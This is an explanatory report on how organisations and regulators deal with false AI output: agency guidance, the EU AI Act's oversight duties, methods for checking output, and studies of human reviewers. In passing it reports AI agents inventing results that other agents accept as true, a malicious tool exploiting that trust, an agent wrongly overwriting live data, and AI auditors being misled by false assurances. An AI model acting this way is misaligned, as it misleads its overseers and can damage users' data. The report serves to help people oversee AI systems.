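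A ban may also lead staff to use chatbots secretly, for example on their own phones, and their employer can't require a review of output it doesn't know about. In its top AI security actions, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security asks organisations to find unapproved models on their networks and set rules for this "shadow AI".

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence*, which summarises advice led by the French agency ANSSI, recommends matching a system's autonomy to the risk and prohibiting the use of AI to automate critical actions.

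In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including the Australian Signals Directorate, tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

Keeping the task low-risk is difficult. An agent that sorts a customer inbox may later get permission to draft replies, then to send them, then to issue refunds, and each step looks like a small convenience. The agencies therefore want designers to prevent a system approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. They don't intend to limit agents to low-risk work permanently. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's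 autonomy and access.

### Designing systems that expect false output

*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2024) wrote with agencies from ten other countries, asks organisations to prepare before anyone checks an answer. They should first find out whether a system is prone to hallucination and, if it classifies data, how often it raises false alarms or misses something. A trial in a low-stakes setting, with success criteria agreed beforehand, can help. They should then train staff on how far they can rely on the output and how to validate it. An incident plan should cover errors as well as attacks, and name the people responsible for dealing with them.

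In its top AI actions, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends human checkpoints in automated workflows, "truth checking" for critical outputs, fallback procedures, and emergency shutdowns for high-impact actions. It also recommends that a person review code for made-up software components that an attacker could appropriate, as in slopsquatting. That review would work better alongside an approved-package list than in place of one.

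To support its advice on checkpoints, the Centre describes an HR technology company that removed human review from its screening of job candidates. Biased decisions went unchecked, and the company brought the reviewers back after legal scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The case shows the danger of having no reviewers, but the Centre does not say how many biased decisions the reviewers catch now that they are back.

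The 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners deals most fully with errors that spread. It describes a system in which separate agents plan a task, retrieve information and carry out the work. A small flaw that no attacker caused makes the agents keep replanning and passing unclear jobs to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some of the work then fails, agents fill the gaps with hallucinated results, and other agents accept those results as true. Eventually one agent picks a malicious tool, which exploits this trust to spread more false information and reach sensitive data.

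The agencies recommend confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources, and having redundant agents check each other. Redundancy helps less if the agents make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. The agencies also warn that an agent grounded in documents may still answer from what it learned in training, often without making that clear. They therefore want agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from.

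The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an agent needs human approval. This matters because an agent that has misunderstood a situation will also misjudge the risk. The agent that mistook a database timeout for an empty table wouldn't request approval, but a fixed rule requiring approval for every overwrite of live data would catch the mistake.

The agencies also want agents to stop and call a person when uncertain. This does not catch the many hallucinations that occur without the agent registering any uncertainty. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so some hallucinations go uncaught. They conclude that organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

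### AI in plants and utilities

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that controls physical systems such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic lights. A false AI output in these systems can injure people. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

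The agencies warn that a hallucination could give plant operators false information, and conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". "Safety" here means physical safety, so the warning would cover a decision to keep a turbine running or open a relief valve. This is one of the firmest statements on false output in any agency's guidance, but the document's disclaimer says that compliance is voluntary.

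CISA and its partners say companies typically use LLMs in their business systems, sometimes on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machinery. But an LLM that never makes a safety decision may still write the summary that an engineer reads before making one. The agencies list unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and production halts as possible results of false information from an LLM.

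As a first protection, they recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature or voltage, or against their own senses. If an AI system reports that a pump is running normally, an operator can hold a vibration meter against the casing, feel for heat and listen for grinding, without needing to understand how the model reached its answer.

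The comparison works only if the second reading is independent. If the AI and the control-room display both take their data from the same broken thermometer, they will agree and both be wrong. An independent sensor can also reveal an error that a range check would miss. For example, if the safe range is 60 to 80 degrees and the true temperature is 95, an AI report of 72 would pass the range check, but a second thermometer would show that the temperature is too high.

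Operators also need to keep their manual skills. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment without it, and may miss a critical sign because the AI missed it. They recommend written procedures for normal work and emergencies, and training to keep people competent alongside the AI. They don't say how often operators should practise. A plant could, for example, run one shift a month without the AI, which would also show whether the remaining staff can run the plant manually.

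These skills matter because the agencies' failsafe is to return to conventional automation or manual control. An operator should set thresholds in advance, so that the plant stops using the AI if its performance falls too far. The company should also add the AI's possible failures to its existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the system. The failsafe depends on the older controls still working, so a company that removes them to save money would lose it.

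How much time people have to catch an error depends on whether the AI advises or acts. If it only recommends maintenance, engineers can put each recommendation through the plant's usual process for approving changes. If it controls equipment directly, the agencies warn that a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They advise limiting how much the AI controls without a person involved, and using safety thresholds or other sensors to trigger human intervention.

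The agencies want AI vendors to tell customers about any sign that a system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, much as companies commonly disclose security vulnerabilities in their products. This applies whether or not anyone could use the error in an attack. If one water company finds that a tool misreads a certain type of valve, for example, every other customer needs to know. A plant that wants such notices should write them into its contract, along with the right to switch AI features off.

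The agencies also ask operators to understand how a system's false alarms compare with how often real faults occur. Suppose 10 of 1,000 weekly checks on a plant's generators come shortly before a breakdown. A system that catches 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 990 checks will produce about 59 alarms, of which about 15% are real. Operators who investigate about 50 false alarms for every 9 real ones may stop taking alarms seriously, even though the system is right in about 95% of checks.

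The guidance covers missed faults less thoroughly in its worked example, a hypothetical plan to use AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. Wrongly reporting a failing generator as healthy could do more harm, and the plan's success measures (25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness) would not show the problem until breakdowns had begun. A plant using the example as a template should add a limit on missed failures.

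### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them in their work. Article 2 extends the Act to providers outside the EU that sell into it, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The accuracy and oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in certain areas, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among them. Others are high-risk because they are products that EU law already regulates, or safety components of such products.

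A general-purpose assistant can also be high-risk. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the classification depends on the provider's instructions, technical documentation and marketing. If these don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as intended for them. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

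Even on this broad reading, much false output falls outside the duties. The Act covers only the police uses it lists, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence. An EU police force that used an ordinary office AI assistant to draft a report on football supporters might therefore owe no duty under Article 14 or 15. The same is true of a consultant's report or an airline's chatbot.

In July 2026, the EU narrowed what counts as a safety function for AI in machinery and infrastructure. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance don't qualify. A tool sold to cut a pumping station's electricity bill has no safety function, even if engineers use its readings to decide whether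 a pipe is safe. The agencies' OT guidance would still apply to those engineers, because it concerns how people use the output, whatever the seller intended.

### Accuracy, oversight and the deployer's duties

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems with an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout the system's life. They must make systems resilient to errors and faults, for example with backups, and protect them against attacks such as data poisoning. These requirements cover both accuracy and protection from tampering, which is close to Schneier's broad sense of integrity.

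The Act requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use, but it sets no error rate. The choice of measure matters. If 50 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable, a screening tool that rejects all 1,000 is right 95% of the time but finds none of the suitable ones. A buyer needs to know how many suitable applicants the tool rejects and how many unsuitable ones it accepts.

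Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule or ignore that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a decision that a person will make.

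Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, because an overseer can know about the bias and still approve a wrong answer. A provider might argue that a warning on the screen achieves it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

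Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend it and warn the provider if it may pose a serious risk. Before first use, public bodies and some private deployers must assess the system's effect on people's rights, and the assessment must cover how they will carry out human oversight. According to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, this assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. EDRi worries that organisations will rely on their existing data protection assessments and overlook other rights.

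### Delayed until 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, but the Omnibus postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

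According to the European Union, the delay was mainly because the technical standards that would help providers comply weren't ready, and neither were the national arrangements for assessing systems. The lack of standards directly affects compliance with Article 15, because without them providers have little guidance on what level of accuracy is appropriate.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers all AI systems. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. According to the EU, strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and were especially burdensome for small ones. The EU instead offers training, information and shared good practice through the Commission and member states.

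ECNL, a civil society organisation, objects in *AI Omnibus* that softening Article 4 weakens human oversight. It argues that people who understand AI less well may lack the skill or confidence to challenge it, for example when deciding who receives welfare payments. For high-risk systems, the amendment will matter less once Article 26 applies, because that article separately requires overseers to be competent and trained. Until then, the softened Article 4 is the Act's main training duty, and for ordinary chatbots it will remain so afterwards.

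### Whether the overseer can do the job

ECNL's objection reflects a wider problem with using human oversight as a legal remedy. Requiring a person to check AI output can make that person responsible for errors without making the errors easier to find.

A benefits officer might have four minutes to approve each AI recommendation when reading the claimant's file takes 15. The employer could still show that it had appointed a trained person with the authority to overrule the system. If the system wrongly refused a claim, the officer would be on record as having approved the refusal, and might be blamed for an error that the workload made almost impossible to catch.

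The EU AI Act gives a regulator some grounds to object if overseers have too little time. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and the "support" that Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers could reasonably include enough time. But neither article sets a minimum time or requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. NIST's profile also lacks these requirements, but the omission matters more in a law that treats oversight as a protection for people's rights.

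The Commission's draft guidelines answer part of the objection. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because the system's purpose and area of use stay the same. A provider therefore can't avoid the accuracy duty by pointing to the reviewer, but the guidelines don't show that the reviewer will catch the remaining errors.

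The OT guidance offers a more practical answer, although it also states that humans are ultimately responsible for safety. A plant operator with a separate thermometer, training in manual operation and a way to switch the AI off has a realistic chance of catching a false reading. For the benefits officer, the equivalent would be the original file and enough time to read it. The European Commission plans further guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, and could use them to ask for evidence that overseers find errors under normal working conditions.

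## Ways of checking AI output, and where each one fails

A benefits officer who has the claimant's file and enough time still needs a way to check the AI's recommendation against the file. The main methods compare the output with a cited source, a set of supplied documents, the model's other answers, another model's judgement, or the result of a test or calculation, and each method misses any error that its comparison doesn't expose.

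### Three steps in checking a source

A source check tests whether the work cited for a claim exists, whether it contains what the draft attributes to it, and whether that evidence supports the draft's conclusion.

Suppose an AI-drafted paper recommends that a county council move its whole call centre to home working. The draft cites page 14 of the council's 2024 staff survey for the claim that 62% of staff resolve more calls at home. The survey exists, the title and year are right, and page 14 is about home working, so the reference passes the first step, which checks that the source is real. But the 62% on page 14 is the share of staff who would *like* to work from home. The claim fails the second step, which checks that the source supports it, and a reviewer has to open the survey to find the error.

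Software can largely automate checking that a source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten AI systems. Between 3% and 13% had probably never existed, depending on the system. Their program requests each address and, if the page is missing, looks for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A missing page was probably real once if the archive has a copy, and probably invented otherwise.

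Rao and colleagues then let three models run the program on their own drafts and replace bad links. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The program couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, so a person still has to open those.

A lookup also has to match every part of the reference. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a citation whose volume and page number belonged to a different case from the one named. Searching for the volume and page number alone would not have revealed the error. A missing record, however, does not prove that a citation was invented. In the paper's tests, 132 genuine citations were absent from CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

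Checking that a source contains the claim is harder, and citations from current systems fail this check far more often. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time.

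When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and stayed on topic, so a long list of relevant sources does not show that a report is well supported.

These figures may overstate the problem somewhat. A language model did the scoring, and the researchers checked only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. Their software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences the citation wasn't meant to support.

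A source can contain what the draft attributes to it and still not justify the conclusion. Suppose page 14 of the council's survey did show that home workers resolve more calls. If the council lets only experienced staff work from home, their experience may explain the difference, and moving new recruits home might achieve nothing. Similarly, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a genuine legal citation is reliable only if it supports the point for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court.

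Models often leave out the warning that would alert a reader to a weak inference. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence couldn't show that one caused the other. The models held back from a causal conclusion in at least 92% of trials when the request was academic, but in only 7% to 18% when it was for practical advice on the same figures.

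One follow-up sentence, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases. But the evidence was inadequate in all six of Okumura's scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same sentence would make models doubt sound evidence.

### Grounding answers in documents

Grounding gives the model sources before it writes. In the usual design, retrieval-augmented generation, search software picks the passages that best match the question, by shared keywords or similar meaning, and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer, usually with citations.

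Giving a model a source passage reduces invention because the model can take a name or date from the passage instead of generating a likely one. Models can do badly without one. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four older models, including GPT-4o, for academic references from memory. In every test, they could confirm that no more than 47.5% of a model's references existed, though some of the rest may have been real works missing from the two databases they searched.

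A model grounded in retrieved documents can still misread a passage, and the search may return the wrong one. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study of legal research tools, established this when vendors were promoting grounding as the solution and LexisNexis was advertising "hallucination-free" legal citations. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was factually wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one query in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compares these rates with one of at least 58% for general-purpose models in earlier research, so grounding helped a great deal, but the tools still hallucinated far more often than the advertising implied.

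Many of the errors involved real cases. One Westlaw answer named a US Supreme Court case but gave the opposite of what the Court had decided. A Lexis+ AI answer presented an old rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. A lawyer who clicked on the link would have found a real case on the right subject, and would have had to read it to discover the mistake.

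Companies have since replaced those tools and models, but the same kinds of failure appear in newer tests. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight retrieval systems answering questions on a national civil code and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The best system, GPT-5 with a keyword search, included at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers on the civil code and 20% on the GDPR. The worst systems, built on a small Llama model, did so in nearly half of their answers.

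GPT-5's answers on the GDPR averaged 18 claims, and 1.5% of them were unsupported. Errors this rare are hard to find with spot checks. If an answer has one unsupported claim among its 18, a reader who checks three at random has a one-in-six chance of picking it.

The results also depended on the search method and the questions. When the search matched meaning instead of keywords, GPT-5's rate on the GDPR rose from 20% to 36%. The keyword version's rate on the civil code rose from 8% to 34% when an outside legal expert wrote the questions. An organisation therefore has to test the whole system on questions from its own staff.

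The systems were particularly weak on questions that rest on a false assumption. One was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did.

### Outdated and ignored documents

A model that follows a document faithfully can give wrong answers when the document is out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance on medicine, law, software or platform rules had changed. When they added one genuine but superseded document to questions that the models had answered correctly from memory, a Llama model got 30% of them wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When they also instructed the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

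Outdated documents can mislead stronger models too. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had originally got right after it was given an outdated document.

Search software often can't screen out the old version of a document. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions are worded almost identically, so they match a question about the policy equally well. The paper reports that one system that tracks versions correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

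Ahmed and colleagues found that putting dates on documents did little by itself, but stating when the guidance stopped applying worked much better. With that end date, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and the larger Llama model did so in at least 47. An organisation can easily write "valid until 30 June 2025" at the top of a superseded policy, or remove the policy from the collection, but either way somebody has to know that the policy has changed.

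Sometimes a model has the right documents and doesn't use them. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test on scientific questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave highly relevant answers that came mainly from what they had learned in training. The documents they cited often didn't contain the claims. Such an answer may well be true, but a reader can't confirm it from the citations.

Errors also enter when a system combines several sources. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced mistakes through three open-source research systems, in which separate agents search, take notes and write a report. Agents that extracted or summarised material from one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. One system's search agent, which summarised all the documents from a query together, made mistakes in 62%. These figures include missing or incomplete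 citations as well as hallucinations. For a reviewer with limited time, sentences that combine sources are the best place to start.

### Asking the same question several times

Some errors show up when a model gives different answers to the same question. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for the same birthday. Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers, which requires no outside source. SelfCheckGPT, a tool that Das and colleagues mention, works this way.

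Simply comparing the wording would raise too many alarms, because "30 days" and "a month of thirty days" are different text with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, a measure that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by grouping the answers first. The software asks the question several times, with random sampling switched on. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. In its simplest form, the measure is

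H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum covers all the groups. H is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread over more groups.

Suppose a manager asks ten times how much notice a contract requires. Five answers amount to 30 days, three to 60 and two to 90. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

If nine answers meant 30 days and one meant 60, H would be about 0.33. Ten different answers would give 2.30. The organisation picks a threshold above which the system abstains or refers the question to a person. With a threshold of 0.5, the nine-to-one split would pass and the five-three-two split wouldn't. The right threshold depends on the task, so the organisation has to set it using questions with known answers.

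The formula doesn't measure whether the answers are true, so if the contract requires 45 days and all ten answers give 30, H is still zero. Nearly a third of GPT-5's wrong answers passed Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check, a simpler version of the method, because GPT-5 had classified its two answers as agreeing.

Taking more samples doesn't help catch an error that the model makes consistently. The error may be the model's most probable output, as with many invented package names. In a grounded system, the search may return the same outdated policy every time, so the model may repeat the same wrong figure.

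The method can also raise false alarms, since a question such as "What are the risks of this supplier?" has many good answers. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing every pair adds 45 comparisons. The method suits short factual questions whose answers a reader can't easily look up.

### Using a second model as the checker

A second model can do some of the reading that source checks require. Given a claim and the cited passage, it returns a verdict with reasons. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model set-ups on real legal citations with deliberate alterations. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the altered citation pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page number changed, so that the passage came from the right case but the wrong part of it, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court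 opinions.

The models tended to accept a passage because it was on the right topic. The council's survey would be difficult for the same reason, since page 14 is about home working. Some apparent misses may have been correct, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the same point. Legal analysts agreed with 84% to 88% of the test's labels, so such cases explain only part of the gap.

Checkers that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. In a document with 100 citations, five of them to the wrong page, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about two of the five errors and wrongly flag about four good citations, based on the rates Verma measured on court opinions. GPT-4o would catch three and wrongly flag 33. Instructing a model to verify the cited page raised the detection rate by 10 to 28 percentage points but also increased false alarms.

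Giving the checker search tools helps it find more errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and let agents look up the cases. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, compared with 58% without tools, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error. In documents with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false.

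The agents were slow. GPT-5 averaged 15 steps per excerpt, although a typical excerpt had only two citations, and it reached its limit of 30 steps in nearly 30% of cases. It also caught only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering. However, the agents found more than ten mistakes that human authors had made in the original briefs, which all dated from before 2022.

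A checker from a different company may have the same weaknesses. All 14 of Verma's set-ups struggled with citations to the wrong page of the right case, and the models in Churilov's tests invented many of the same package names. Before paying for two checkers, an organisation can run both on the same set of planted errors and count the errors that both miss.

Claims that accompany a draft can also mislead the checker. In Liu and Gao's October 2026 study, false assurances that a safety check was present misled AI code auditors far more than false alarms did, and the models' answers suggest why. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed the false alarms in 80% of its answers but the false assurances in only 28%, and after an assurance it tended to move on without looking for the check.

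When Liu and Gao asked the model to verify each claim in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Rewording the notes as claims to verify initially raised accuracy by 18 points, but most of that gain disappeared on new code. Separate verification held up better for this model but needed twice as many calls. Showing the auditor which claims had failed worked better than deleting them.

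Liu and Gao studied only code, but a similar risk is plausible for written reports. If a draft comes with a note that its figures have been verified, it is safer to remove the note before the checker sees it, or to check the figures separately.

### Tests, recalculation and formal proof

A program can check some output without human judgement. It tests the output against a specification, which is an exact statement of what counts as correct, and returns a pass or a fail. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the output is.

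Recalculation is the simplest check. If a report states that costs rose from £4.2 million to £5.1 million, "an increase of 18%", a spreadsheet gives 21% and exposes the error. But if the £4.2 million comes from the wrong year, a correctly calculated percentage will pass the check even though the claim is wrong.

Tests check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Suppose a company wants a discount on orders of £100 or more, and a model writes code that applies it only above £100. A test with an order of exactly £100 catches the error, while tests at £50 and £150 pass. If the same model also writes the tests, it may repeat the error in the expected results, and the code will then pass. The expected results should therefore come from the company's discount policy, not from the code.

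A test can also check something narrower than what matters. For example, the reproducers sent to curl showed that a fault existed but not whether it was a vulnerability.

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee because it covers every case the statement describes, not just the cases someone chose to test. Someone writes the claim in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. The program rejects an invented step, however plausible it looks. This makes AI-written proofs unusually safe to rely on, provided the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means.

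Translation into the formal language is the weak point. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems that turn ordinary mathematical reasoning into Lean statements. It altered valid steps to make them false, then checked whether the translations were also false. The systems often turned the false steps into true statements that Lean could prove, without any warning.

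One altered claim involved a number x for which 3ˣ = 5, which makes x about 1.46. A system called Kimina translated x as a whole number, so no value of x met the condition. In logic, a statement about every x that meets an impossible condition is automatically true, so the false claim became provable.

All four systems trained specially for translation often made this error, and the ones that translated correct reasoning best were also the most likely to hide mistakes. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, hid mistakes much less often. A buyer who tested translators only on correct reasoning could therefore choose one of the worst for finding errors.

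Someone who understands the original claim has to read the formal statement, even if nobody reads the proof. Most claims in a business report can't be checked by formal proof, because no one can write an exact specification for a claim such as "this supplier is reliable".

### The methods compared

| Method | Error caught or prevented | Error missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that a source exists | Invented works and web addresses | A real source that doesn't contain the claim | Low with software, plus a person's time for paywalled or unlisted sources |
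| Comparing the claim with the source | Misquotations and misread figures | A conclusion the evidence doesn't justify | Reading time for every claim |
| Judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Correlation presented as cause, or law from the wrong jurisdiction | Contrary evidence that the draft leaves out | An expert's time |
| Grounding in documents | Invention where the documents hold the answer | Misreadings, outdated documents and claims added from training | Building the collection and keeping it current |
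| Repeated sampling | Guesses that change from one answer to the next | Errors the model repeats | About ten times the price of one answer for ten samples, plus comparisons |
| Second model as checker | Sources on the wrong subject and many misquotations | The wrong passage on the right subject, and errors both models make | From one call per claim to about 15 steps per excerpt, plus time spent on false alarms |
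| Tests and recalculation | Wrong sums and code that fails a chosen case | Wrong inputs and cases nobody specified | Writing the tests, after which repeats are cheap |
| Formal proof | Any invalid step in the proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended claim | Specialist work to write and review the statement |

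## How reliably people catch errors in AI-drafted material

Most of these checks still need a person at some point, for example to open a paywalled source or decide whether a flagged citation is wrong. In many organisations, the only check is a colleague reading the draft. Experiments suggest that how many errors that colleague will find varies greatly with the kind of error and how well they know the subject.

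### How to score a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 AI-written summaries, 20 of which contain an error. If the reviewer flags 15 of those 20, the detection rate is 75%, and accepting the other five is overreliance. If the reviewer also flags 8 of the 80 error-free summaries, the false alarm rate is 10%, and rejecting those eight is underreliance. An organisation needs both rates, because a reviewer who flags every summary has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

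How often reviewers agree with the AI is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they catch errors, although it is easier to count. Suppose two reviewers each accept 80 of the 100 summaries, so both agree with the AI 80% of the time. One has flagged exactly the 20 that are wrong, while the other has flagged 20 at random, which on average catches four errors and misses 16.

Asking people how well an AI served them does little to reveal its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which participants found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

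The review is mainly about assistants that organisations offer under their own name, such as an airline's chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Suppose a company's assistant tells an employee that parental leave is 12 weeks when the policy gives 16. The employee may never doubt the answer, or may doubt it but check an old copy of the policy. Some employees would find the right figure and still use the assistant's because it carries the company's name.

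All 18 experiments in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine skepticism, so researchers know more about how often people act on false answers than about whether they doubt or check them first. Blanchard and colleagues also found few direct studies of organisations' own AI assistants. Most of the evidence comes from quizzes, search tasks and simulated advice.

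### Slips and errors of meaning

The most detailed detection rates come from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that recruited 2,784 online workers in the US to check figures. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to mark the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored each worker on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

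Workers caught 82% of slips such as two confused digits. They caught about 77% of errors where the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules on what counts as a company's emissions to spot the mistake, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Each rate rests on very few tables, so the gap between 82% and 77% may mean little, but the drop to 31% is large.

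Weak understanding also produced false alarms. A figure for the phone company BlackBerry was correct, but to recognise this, workers had to know that there are two accepted ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers handled the figure correctly.

Overall, the workers judged about two-thirds of the seven figures correctly, about ten percentage points more than the 57% they would have scored by marking every figure incorrect.

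A proofreader looking for slips would have had a good chance of spotting a misprint in the West Midlands Police report, but the invented football match had no visible flaw.

### Following wrong advice

People can encounter false answers when they review a finished draft, but also when they ask an assistant for help with a question they are trying to answer themselves. In a laboratory, Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together, and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. The pen costs 5p, but many people first think it costs 10p.

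A third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. These participants consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time and its right answers 93% of the time, so they could tell good advice from bad, but not well.

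The 80% doesn't measure how much harm the AI did, because people who chose to consult it may have been the ones who would have failed anyway. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable evidence. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with the AI got 71% right when it was set to be accurate and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

If the two settings were equally common, people with the AI would average about 51%, better than people without it. An organisation that measured only average performance would have recorded a small improvement and missed that the AI made results worse on half of the puzzles. Participants wouldn't have reported the problem, since those with the AI rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without.

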